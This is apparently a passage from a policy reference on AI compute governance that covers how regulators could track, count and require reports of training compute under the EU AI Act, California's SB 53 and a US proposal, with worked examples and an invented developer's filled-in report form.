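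Ten megawatts can power about 6,900 H100s if all of it goes to the servers. At 34% utilisation, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 50 days but would need more than 16 months to reach 10^26. Enforcing the lower threshold therefore requires considering many more foreign sites.

Egan and Heim want governments to cooperate through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that do not meet them. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach", in which only countries that adopt compute oversight could buy the most advanced chips. Such a club could give a regulator access to foreign records, but the United States might lose chip sales. The approach also works only while the United States and its allies lead in making advanced chips. Without such cooperation, strict rules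 in one country may move the business and its records to another.

### Leases of whole sites

A provider that hands over an entire site to one customer may be unable to report much about how the site is used, even if the provider is honest, independent and nearby. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the campus's only user or by far the largest.

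If Anthropic has the whole campus, 90 days of chip-hours at 34% utilisation come to about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. That could be a single run, twelve runs of 10^26 operations each, or no large runs. A provider can normally use billing records to narrow down its customers, but here there is only one, so the records show little more than that the site was operating.

The provider may know more, depending on how it rents out the machines. With a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on each server, so the provider cannot read the chips' activity counters. Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls the network, so it can see which machines exchange data. A landlord whose tenant installs its own network may be able to measure only the tenant's electricity use.

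The lease is a good place to fix this, because the provider and the tenant have to negotiate one anyway. A rule could require leases above a certain capacity to name a party that must keep power and network records for the site. Otherwise, when a tenant uses its own equipment, the regulator would again have to rely on the developer's logs.

### Runs split between providers

Suppose a developer rents 13,000 H100s from each of three providers and uses them together for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Each provider supplies about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, a third of a 10^26 threshold, but the total is 1.02 × 10^26, which exceeds it.

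The largest developers may split a run this way without meaning to, because they rent from several companies to get more chips than one can supply. A rule that applies the threshold to each provider's bill will miss the run either way. The threshold should apply to the whole training effort, and each provider should have to keep a record well before its own share reaches the threshold.

Egan and Heim recommend warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. Neither would go off in this example, because each provider sees only 34%. The screen based on the fastest possible use of the chips would give all three providers reason to ask the customer what it was doing, because each bills for 28 million chip-hours, twice the 14 million that a 10^26 run needs at minimum.

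Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate operations per second as well as the total, which would also help find training that totals alone miss when a customer trains part of a model with one provider and continues with another, as some may do. The table compares three ways of renting that produce the same 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

| Rental | Total each provider sees | Chips each provider supplies | Record that shows the size |
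|---|---|---|---|
| One provider for 90 days | 1.02 × 10^26 | 39,000 | The provider's total |
| Three providers at the same time, for 90 days | 3.4 × 10^25 | 13,000 | The three totals added together |
| Three providers in turn, for 30 days each | 3.4 × 10^25 | 39,000 | The rate at any one provider, or the three totals |

A rule could make providers open a file on any customer with enough chips to reach 10^26 operations within 90 days. That takes about 38,000 H100s, so each of the three successive providers would have a file from the first day. The simultaneous rentals would not qualify, because 13,000 chips alone would need about 265 days to reach 10^26. Extending the rule's window to a year would lower the threshold to about 9,400 H100s and cover both cases.

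The lower trigger would cover more customers. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, which would keep the increase small. They wrote in 2023, when clusters of 10,000 chips were much less common, so the burden is probably greater now, though the duty is still only to keep a file, not to send a report.

### Adding up the records

Someone has to combine the three totals, and must know that the three customers are the same company, which may have signed up through different subsidiaries. Egan and Heim's proposed checks include a tax number or similar identifier and the names of the people who ultimately own the customer. A regulator could use these to group the accounts under one parent.

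Providers could compare their customer lists directly, but they are competitors, and US antitrust law may restrict what they share. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or a new law to protect a properly designed exchange. US antitrust authorities have said that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats, which is an encouraging precedent. Private set intersection could also help, because it lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

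It may be simpler for each provider to send its large-customer records to the regulator, which can add up the figures itself. Competitors would then learn nothing about one another, although the regulator would hold a very sensitive database. Either way, the three totals could belong to three separate models, and the regulator would need information from the developer to find out.

Traffic records can help show whether the sites worked together. Providers meter data entering and leaving their clusters, and Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring the volume of data and the addresses a cluster communicates with. They warn that this will be difficult unless providers share information. They also think new training methods that need far less communication make it much easier to split a run between providers, but they are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it.

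Some bank customers break up large transfers to stay under the public reporting threshold, which for US banks is $10,000 in a day. Some AI developers should be expected to split training runs for the same reason if the compute threshold is public. Congress eventually made the banking practice, known as "structuring", a crime. A compute rule could similarly prohibit dividing a run to avoid a report, while still letting developers use several providers for ordinary reasons.

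The banking rules also needed enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators neglected the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports and more attempts by customers to evade reporting.

In response to the worry about split runs, Heim and colleagues argue that if the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, the next generation will need about ten times as much compute, and a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to keep every share below the threshold. This was a good argument in 2024 and still applies to the very largest runs. It doesn't apply to a run only just above the threshold, and 10^26 operations is no longer the frontier. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025.

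### One company, many sites

A company can also spread a large run over several of its own sites. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed training" and reserve "decentralised training" for projects in which many contributors supply hardware without a central coordinator. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own portion of the training data. The sites then exchange results and update all the copies together.

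Companies already train single models in more than one data centre. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites are not public. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that NVIDIA tested splitting training of a model with 340 billion weights between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

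Epoch AI also assessed whether a much larger and more spread-out run would be feasible. Its hypothetical network connects 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and uses 10 gigawatts of power. In about 100 days it could perform 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's training required. Communication between the sites would add at most five days, and the fibre network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres.

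Large-scale training across a network of data centres far apart is technically feasible, but Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites while they can get enough electricity for them. Linked sites need more permits and engineering, and more things can fail. Microsoft is nevertheless planning such a network.

These runs are mainly a problem for rules that count each building separately. Under Executive Order 14110's single-site definition, two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have been below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. At Epoch AI's hypothetical scale, that definition would still cover every site, since the smallest of the 23 would have about six times the threshold capacity.

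A training run split across several sites is fairly easy to find if they all belong to one cloud provider. Heim and colleagues say a provider has a consolidated view of its infrastructure and customers, so it can combine records from its own data centres. A rule should therefore place the reporting duty on the company, not the individual site.

### Training over the internet

Decentralised training is harder to record because the hardware may belong to hundreds of owners. Large runs were once impractical over ordinary internet connections. With standard data parallelism, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over a typical home connection would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

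With newer methods, participants exchange results less often. DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, lets each participant complete up to 500 training steps before communicating, with only a small loss in the model's performance. The loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting compute by a third, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as many operations as a centralised one to achieve the same result.

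The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, in about 6 × 10^22 operations. Kryś and colleagues observe that such models do worse on tests than others of similar size. Epoch AI compares INTELLECT-1 with a much smaller model that used about as much compute and finds that the two perform similarly. Both can be right, but Epoch AI's comparison is more relevant to a compute threshold because it matches models by compute. It suggests that operations in a decentralised run are almost as useful as those in an ordinary one, at least at this scale.

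The largest training runs over the internet up to December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that speed it would take three and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, but about 129 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

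Decentralised runs have been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they can find enough hardware to do so this decade. It looked at two earlier projects that pooled computers around the world:

- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, had enough capacity at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.
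- **Bitcoin's network** contains equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

Based on these comparisons, Epoch AI thinks that today's decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. That range is too wide to help a rule-maker much with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The outlook is more worrying for the EU, whose threshold is 10^25, because one more year of twentyfold growth would take the largest run from 6 × 10^23 to about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

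Some critics think this trend undermines compute rules altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require controlling computing in general. The paper treats this as the strongest sceptical position and warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

Current evidence does not support going that far. The new methods reduce communication but not the number of operations, and Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any improvement and still have far more chips. Records from a few big companies should therefore remain useful for tracking the largest models for several years. Mueller's objection is stronger for models well below the frontier, which many more groups could train together.

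Cloud records would be little help with models trained jointly by many contributors, since each contributor's bill may be tiny and some would use their own machines. A rule could instead require the organisation that coordinates the run to report it, since that organisation has to keep track of the participants and check their work. This would cover today's projects. Some developers want to remove the coordinator and have participants organise and verify the training themselves. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no project had fully achieved this. If one does, no single organisation would have the records or the duty to report them.

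## Decide which compute counts towards the total

A regulator with a complete record of a developer's chip-hours would still have to decide which of them count towards a particular model. The final training run is the last step of a long project, and rules differ on how much of the earlier work to include. The same model can therefore be above a threshold under one rule and below it under another.

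### Where the operations go

Developers usually begin work on a language model with small experiments. They then pre-train the model on trillions of tokens, or word fragments. Pre-training compute counts towards the total under every rule, so the disputes are about whether to include compute used before and after it.

After pre-training, developers improve the model with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning compute is easy to count, though another company may do the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model generates many answers that may never be used to update its weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so counting only the training steps can miss much of the compute if the developer discards most of the answers.

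Compute used for other models may count too. Synthetic data is training material that a model generated, and that model may be much larger than the one that learns from it. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", so the student can take little compute to train even if the teacher took a lot. Developers also merge finished models, for instance by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. If two models each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the merged model's total is either 1.2 × 10^26 operations or practically none, depending on whether the original training counts.

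Some compute contributes nothing to the finished model. Suppose a run on 38,000 H100s goes wrong on day 60, and the developer restarts from the weights saved on day 40. At 34% utilisation, the 20 lost days used about 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

A finished model can also do better by using more compute for each answer, as "reasoning" models do. The rules discussed here do not count this inference-time compute, which doesn't change the weights. Excluding it makes sense for a threshold that should apply before release, since the total depends on how many people use the model. But two models with equal training compute can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

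### The EU guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed official rules for counting compute. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission counts training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it uses a threshold of 10^23 operations and counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the weights. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, developers need a cumulative total that, as a general rule, includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

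The cumulative total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It must also count the compute used to train any existing weights that it merges or builds on. The guidelines do not list the compute used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning, but the general rule and the treatment of synthetic data both suggest that it counts.

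Developers may leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-team tests
- research and failed experiments that helped only because people learned from them
- the training of teacher models used in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- calculations that a chip repeats to save memory.

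Some of these exclusions have odd results. If a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's private output, it counts the operations that produced the output but not those that trained the teacher. A developer could apparently reduce its total by putting its synthetic data online, though its competitors could then use the data too.

The rules are also unclear on whether compute used after release counts. A recital in the AI Act describes the total as covering activities "prior to deployment". But the Commission regards later changes by the same developer as part of the same model and wants developers to monitor compute throughout the model's life. A developer that adds a large round of reinforcement learning after release should probably count that compute, but could argue otherwise.

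### Two ways to estimate, and a 30% margin

Developers may use any method that is accurate enough, and the European Commission describes two. One of them, the hardware-based approach, is the four-term formula from the start of this reference. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours at an assumed 50% utilisation, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 34% utilisation, the total would be about 4.5 × 10^23.

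The architecture-based approach ignores the chips and works from the design of the model. The developer multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For large language models that use all their weights on every token, this simplifies to:

**training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens**

A model with 600 million weights and 36 trillion training tokens therefore took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. The shortcut covers only tokens the model learned from, so a developer has to separately add the compute used to generate synthetic data and to generate answers during reinforcement learning.

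All operations count equally, whatever the number format, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic can reach a threshold sooner than one in 16-bit.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, in the developer's best judgement. A developer whose honest estimate is 9.9 × 10^24 need not notify the Commission, even though the true total could be almost 1.3 × 10^25. Developers must make their first estimate before pre-training starts, and the drop from 50% to 34% utilisation in the H100 example would alone exceed the 30% margin. In a notification, the developer gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how they arrived at it.

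### When another company modifies the model

Fine-tuning by a different company falls under a separate test. That company becomes the modified model's provider, and so legally responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations.

If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new training data requires more operations on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications reach the limit today.

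The rule does not work well for a chain of modifications. If three unconnected companies each add 30% in turn, the last version has about twice the original's compute, but none of the three has passed the one-third threshold.

The guidelines do not appear to have been updated since July 2025. The European Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only that version in May 2026. Amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Changes may still come, because the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

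### California's wording and a broader proposal

California's SB 53 gives developers much less guidance. Its total includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition does not mention synthetic data, distillation, failed runs or merging, and it sets no estimation method or margin of error. A developer could plausibly either count the compute used to generate training data or leave it out.

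*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader count. Its first principle is to include everything the developer spends on the way to the final system, even if the final run did not strictly need it. The main concern is distillation, as with DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model used to help train it.

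The proposal would exempt free, openly available resources, because anyone can use them and records of how they were made are often poor. To stop developers from releasing half-finished models just to remove them from the count, a regulator could still include anything the developer had released in roughly the previous six months. Compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, would also be exempt.

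Under the other principles, developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to itemise them in a report that others can audit, and regulators would update the standards regularly. Cost and compute would have separate thresholds because a developer can trade one for the other, for example by using synthetic data, which takes more compute but less money than data written by people.

Casper and colleagues say that the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models but the final version does not. They also criticise an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving the same loophole.

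| Item | EU cumulative total | California SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless only to reduce risk |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, but not training the reward model | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | No | Not mentioned | Yes, unless the teacher is free and open |
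| Merged weights | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, unless free and open |
| Abandoned parts of a run | Probably not | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Exploratory research | No | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Answering users after release | No | Not mentioned | No |

### A hypothetical model near 10^26

A hypothetical model has 400 billion weights, and its developer pre-trains it on 30 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, it generates 5 trillion tokens of answers and trains on all of them. Two trillion of the pre-training tokens are synthetic. A private model with 800 billion weights generated them, along with another 10 trillion that the developer rejected. That larger model had been trained on 18 trillion tokens.

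| Item | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 400 billion × 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | (2 + 6) × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data, used | 2 × 800 billion × 2 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data, rejected | 2 × 800 billion × 10 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |
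| Training the larger model | 6 × 800 billion × 18 trillion | 8.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

The items that SB 53 lists add up to 8.8 × 10^25, so on a literal reading the model is below California's threshold of 10^26. The EU's method gives a total of 1.07 × 10^26, and the rejected data accounts for the whole difference. Pre-training alone exceeds the EU's own threshold of 10^25. Casper and colleagues would probably also count the training of the larger model, which nearly doubles the total.

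The larger model took 8.6 × 10^25 operations to pre-train, so this developer could own both models without either exceeding 10^26 on a narrow count. The EU guidelines also allow a 30% margin, so if the true total is 1.07 × 10^26, an honest estimate of 8.3 × 10^25 would be accurate enough.

### How much a narrow count leaves out

Post-training, which covers everything after pre-training, used to take too little compute to matter. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the reinforcement-learning methods behind reasoning models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

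This probably explains why OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many tasks. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers could scale post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, though Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than a year. Counting only pre-training compute would have missed very little of the total in 2023 but could miss half of it now.

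The whole project behind GPT-5 probably used more compute than the one behind GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A total that counted only the compute for final training runs would instead have fallen from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Final runs are a small part of that spending. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs for the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, a tenth of the 2024 R&D figure. The R&D figure was partly a projection, because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The estimate for the final runs is also rough. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, Epoch AI's range is 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which is 86 million to 396 million chip-hours.

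Newer figures from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
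|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares measure spending rather than operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so they perform fewer operations per dollar. If OpenAI's final runs had achieved 34% utilisation and everything else 10%, the final runs would still have accounted for a minority of the operations, about 27%, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

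Not all of the remaining spending belongs to the released models. It includes basic research, experiments and models that the companies never released, as well as synthetic data. The figures therefore show how much spending is open to dispute, but not how much of it a narrow count wrongly omits.

### The cost of counting broadly

The main objection to a broad count is that it would be expensive and the total would still be uncertain. Casper and colleagues concede that their standards could burden developers and that sending detailed accounts to a regulator creates a security risk. They also accept that some research will never be clearly attributable to one model. If an experiment improves the training method for five later models, a developer could count its compute in full for each model, split it evenly among them or leave it out, and each choice is defensible. The Commission avoids this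 problem by excluding research that produces only knowledge.

If a teacher model's total counts towards the total of every student trained from it, a small model that runs on a phone could exceed 10^26 operations because its teacher was very large. The small model would be much less capable than one would expect from that total, and a developer with ten such students would have ten reportable models. Casper and colleagues recognise a related problem with near-identical versions of a model and suggest that regulators might cover developers or "model families" instead of individual models.

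The objection is strong for exploratory research but weak for reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. Both contribute directly to the weights, and a developer can estimate their compute from the number of tokens and the size of the model. A sensible rule would include both in the total. The developer could report a teacher model's training compute separately, without adding it to the student's total. The regulator would then know about the larger model, and the student's total would still be meaningful.

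### What a cloud provider can attribute

A cloud provider can sometimes recognise a large pre-training run, but other work on a model is much harder to identify. Fine-tuning looks like a new, smaller training job, and only the developer knows which weights it started from. Generating synthetic data looks like ordinary inference and may take place at another provider. A provider can see that a run stopped and started again, but not whether the developer kept the earlier work. Merging two models might take only a few minutes on a single machine, so it leaves almost no trace.

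Reinforcement learning can also distort a provider's estimate because it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, and their appendix gives a lower range of 1% to 10%. Suppose the hypothetical model above achieved 34% in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, all with one provider. The provider would bill about 104 million H100-hours. If it applied 34% to all of those hours, it would estimate 1.26 × 10^26 operations, but the actual total would be 8.8 × 10^25.

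Measurements from inside the chip would help with that error but introduce another. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Recalculating them for the whole network adds about two operations per weight to the usual six, so the chip's counters would record about a third more operations than the Commission expects a developer to report.

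When a developer gets synthetic data from another company's model, that company may have a useful third-party record of it, because it can log how much text each account requested. For example, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation, as Denain and Wu note. Such a record identifies the customer and the amount of text, but the number of operations used to generate the text depends on the size of the model, which the seller may keep secret. MiniMax would have to estimate that part of its total, and only MiniMax could say which of its models were trained on the answers.

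## Require a report from the developer

A developer knows which jobs went into each model, what it ran on its own chips, and which compute providers it used. A rule can require it to disclose all of this to an authority in a developer report.

The list of providers is probably the most useful item, because a regulator can use it to find the other records. If a developer rents from three cloud companies through three subsidiaries, a regulator could spend months working out that the accounts belong together. The developer could write the list in a few minutes. Neither the EU's rules nor the US proposal of September 2024 expressly requires such a list.

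### Who has to report

Large AI companies consist of many legal entities. One subsidiary may own the chips while another signs the cloud contracts and employs the researchers. A rule therefore has to specify which company reports for the whole group.

In the EU, the duty to report falls on the company that places the model on the market under its own name. The European Commission (2025) applies this even if that company had another one train the model. The reporting company may then have no training logs, so it needs a contract that gives it access to them. If a group of organisations has a model developed, the group's coordinator is usually responsible, though the Commission assesses each case separately.

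The US proposal defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres. It also covered American companies' foreign branches, but the draft in the Federal Register did not clearly cover their foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under foreign law. An American developer could arguably have trained a model through an Irish subsidiary with staff in Dublin and reported nothing.

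Requiring the parent company to report for every company it controls would solve this. In a joint project, each participant could name the others, and one participant could report the total. Otherwise two partners might each count half of a run and both conclude that they are below the threshold.

### When the report is due

A report before the run gives the regulator the most time, but it contains only a forecast. The EU's rules work this way. Developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate their total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

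A rule could instead require the report only once the developer crosses the threshold. That would avoid reports on runs that never finish, but the reports would come very late. A 90-day run on 40,000 H100s at 34% utilisation reaches 10^26 operations after 86 days. A developer with two weeks to file could finish the run before the regulator heard of it.

The US proposal would have required companies to report on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, each time listing what they planned for the next six months. These reports would have caught most runs before they began, but a company that decided on April 20 to start a run on May 1 could have waited until July 15 to report it, 75 days into the run.

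Only a report after the run can give the actual total. The EU notification contains an estimate, and the guidelines do not expressly require the developer to send the final figure, although the Commission can request it. A better rule would require a short report before the run and a full one within two weeks after it ends.

### What the report contains

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the most detailed official template for this kind of information. A developer fills in the number of weights, the amount of training data and the training compute, each to at least two significant figures. The developer also gives the length of training in days, the number of chip-days for each type of chip, and the method used to measure or estimate compute.

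The form gives two ways to calculate the same total, from the weights and data and from the chip-days, but it requires only one significant figure for chip-days. A developer can write 1 × 10^6 for anything from 950,000 to just under 1.5 million chip-days, which is too imprecise for a useful comparison of the two results.

Even a developer can lack some records. If it cannot estimate energy use because a compute provider has not supplied the data, it may write "N/A" in that field and describe what is missing.

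The form has no field for the names of compute providers and does not separate owned chips from rented ones. The question topics that BIS listed in the US proposal did not include compute providers either, though BIS could have added questions about them.

A rule has to say how to count operations as well as which compute to include. The BIS draft, for example, specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A developer that counted this as one operation would halve its reported total.

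The EU's 30% margin of error is reasonable for a forecast. Once training is over, the developer knows exactly how many weights and tokens it used, so a final report could have a margin of 10%. The European Commission also expects developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimates. A regulator would need that documentation to tell a poor forecast from a dishonest one.

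### Who signs and who can read it

The EU form has no space for a signature, and the BIS draft did not mention one. The Code of Practice requires developers to allocate responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four types as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. None is specifically about compute, so a developer could follow the code without making anyone answerable for the compute figure.

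It would be better if both the head of training infrastructure and the chief financial officer signed the report. The head of training infrastructure knows which jobs went into the model, and the chief financial officer can find every cloud contract and chip purchase because the company had to pay for them. Senior executives at companies listed in the United States already certify the company's financial accounts in a similar way.

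The EU restricts who sees the completed form. Under the code, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, developers keep the form and supply parts of it at the request of the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The office must state its legal basis and purpose, and may request only what is strictly necessary. National authorities must make requests through the AI Office and receive only the order of magnitude of the training compute, so they would see 10^26 where the office sees 1.1 × 10^26. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential and protect it against cyberattacks.

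The US proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which bars officials from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The proposal did not have the EU's separate levels of detail.

### When the estimate changes

Developers often lengthen a run that is going well or add a round of reinforcement learning. In the EU, a developer whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the model's compute throughout its life, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will exceed the threshold. When the Commission has accepted an argument that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the developer must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

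BIS planned to give companies 14 days to complete an incomplete report and seven days to answer a follow-up question, with extensions available for the latter.

Neither system has a simple rule for revising a figure that was already above the threshold. One option is to require an update within two weeks whenever the estimate changes by more than 10% or the developer starts using another compute provider. Prompt corrections should carry no penalty, because a penalty would give developers a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

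### A filled-in form

The form below combines fields from the EU and US instruments with a few new ones. Tarnbeck AI and its suppliers are invented, and the reporting threshold is 10^26 operations.

| Field | Tarnbeck's entry | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tarnbeck AI, reporting also for Tarnbeck Compute, the subsidiary that owns its chips and signs its cloud contracts | EU form; subsidiaries added |
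| Model | Tarn-3, trained from scratch, partly on text generated by Tarn-2 | EU form, expanded |
| Report | Final, August 27, 2027 | EU form has a date and version number |
| Earlier estimates | February 12: 1.0 × 10^26. June 4: 1.1 × 10^26, after a decision on May 28 to train on 40 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion | New |
| Size and data | 450 billion weights; 40 trillion tokens | EU form |
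| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^26 operations | EU notification |
| Method | Calculated from weights and tokens, then compared with chip-hours; accurate to within 10% | EU notification and guidelines |
| Compute providers | Corvane Cloud and Ostrel Compute; no others | New |
| Plans for the next six months | Fine-tuning of Tarn-3 on owned chips, about 2 × 10^24 operations | US proposal |
| Signed by | Head of training infrastructure; chief financial officer | New |

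An attached list assigns each job to the hardware it ran on. All the chips are H100s.

| Job for Tarn-3 | Dates in 2027 | Chips | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | February 8 to 14 | 20,000 owned | 3.36 million | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training | March 1 to June 28 | 20,000 owned | 57.60 million | 6.75 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training, same run | March 1 to June 28 | 12,000 rented from Corvane | 34.56 million | 4.05 × 10^25 |
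| Reinforcement learning | July 5 to August 13 | 10,000 rented from Ostrel | 9.60 million | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | | **105.12 million** | **1.13 × 10^26** |

Tarnbeck's own chips performed 61% of the operations, and no invoice exists for that work. Corvane would probably have noticed a large customer but could not have known that its chips did little more than a third of the work. Corvane billed Tarnbeck for well over 14 million chip-hours, the minimum for a 10^26-operation run, so a screen of its billing records would have flagged Tarnbeck. Ostrel billed for less than that minimum, so the same screen of its records would have ruled Tarnbeck out.

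With this form, a regulator can ask Corvane for an invoice for 34.56 million chip-hours and Ostrel for one for 9.60 million. The regulator also knows that logs should exist for another 61 million chip-hours in Tarnbeck's own building.

The form would not take much effort for a company of this size. BIS estimated that its own, broader survey would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if 15 companies had to respond.

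### The case against self-reporting

A developer would be writing its own report and has a reason to understate its compute, which is easy to do if it reports only a single total. Tarnbeck could report 9.5 × 10^25 operations, stay below the threshold and later claim it made an honest mistake about utilisation, because its true total is well within a 30% margin.

A report with separate fields for each job and provider makes such a lie riskier. To hide a sixth of its operations, Tarnbeck would have to falsify its token count, its chip-hours or both. If it left Ostrel off the list, a regulator could disprove the list with one invoice, and the finance chief who signed the report would find it hard to defend the omission as an estimation error. Requiring developers to name their providers therefore helps enforce the rest of the report.

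Penalties for false statements also matter, but they have to be large enough to deter them. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, but only €15 million for any company with less than €500 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a 10^26-operation run on 38,000 H100s costs about $164 million, so a €15 million fine would add about a tenth to what a well-funded start-up spends on the run.

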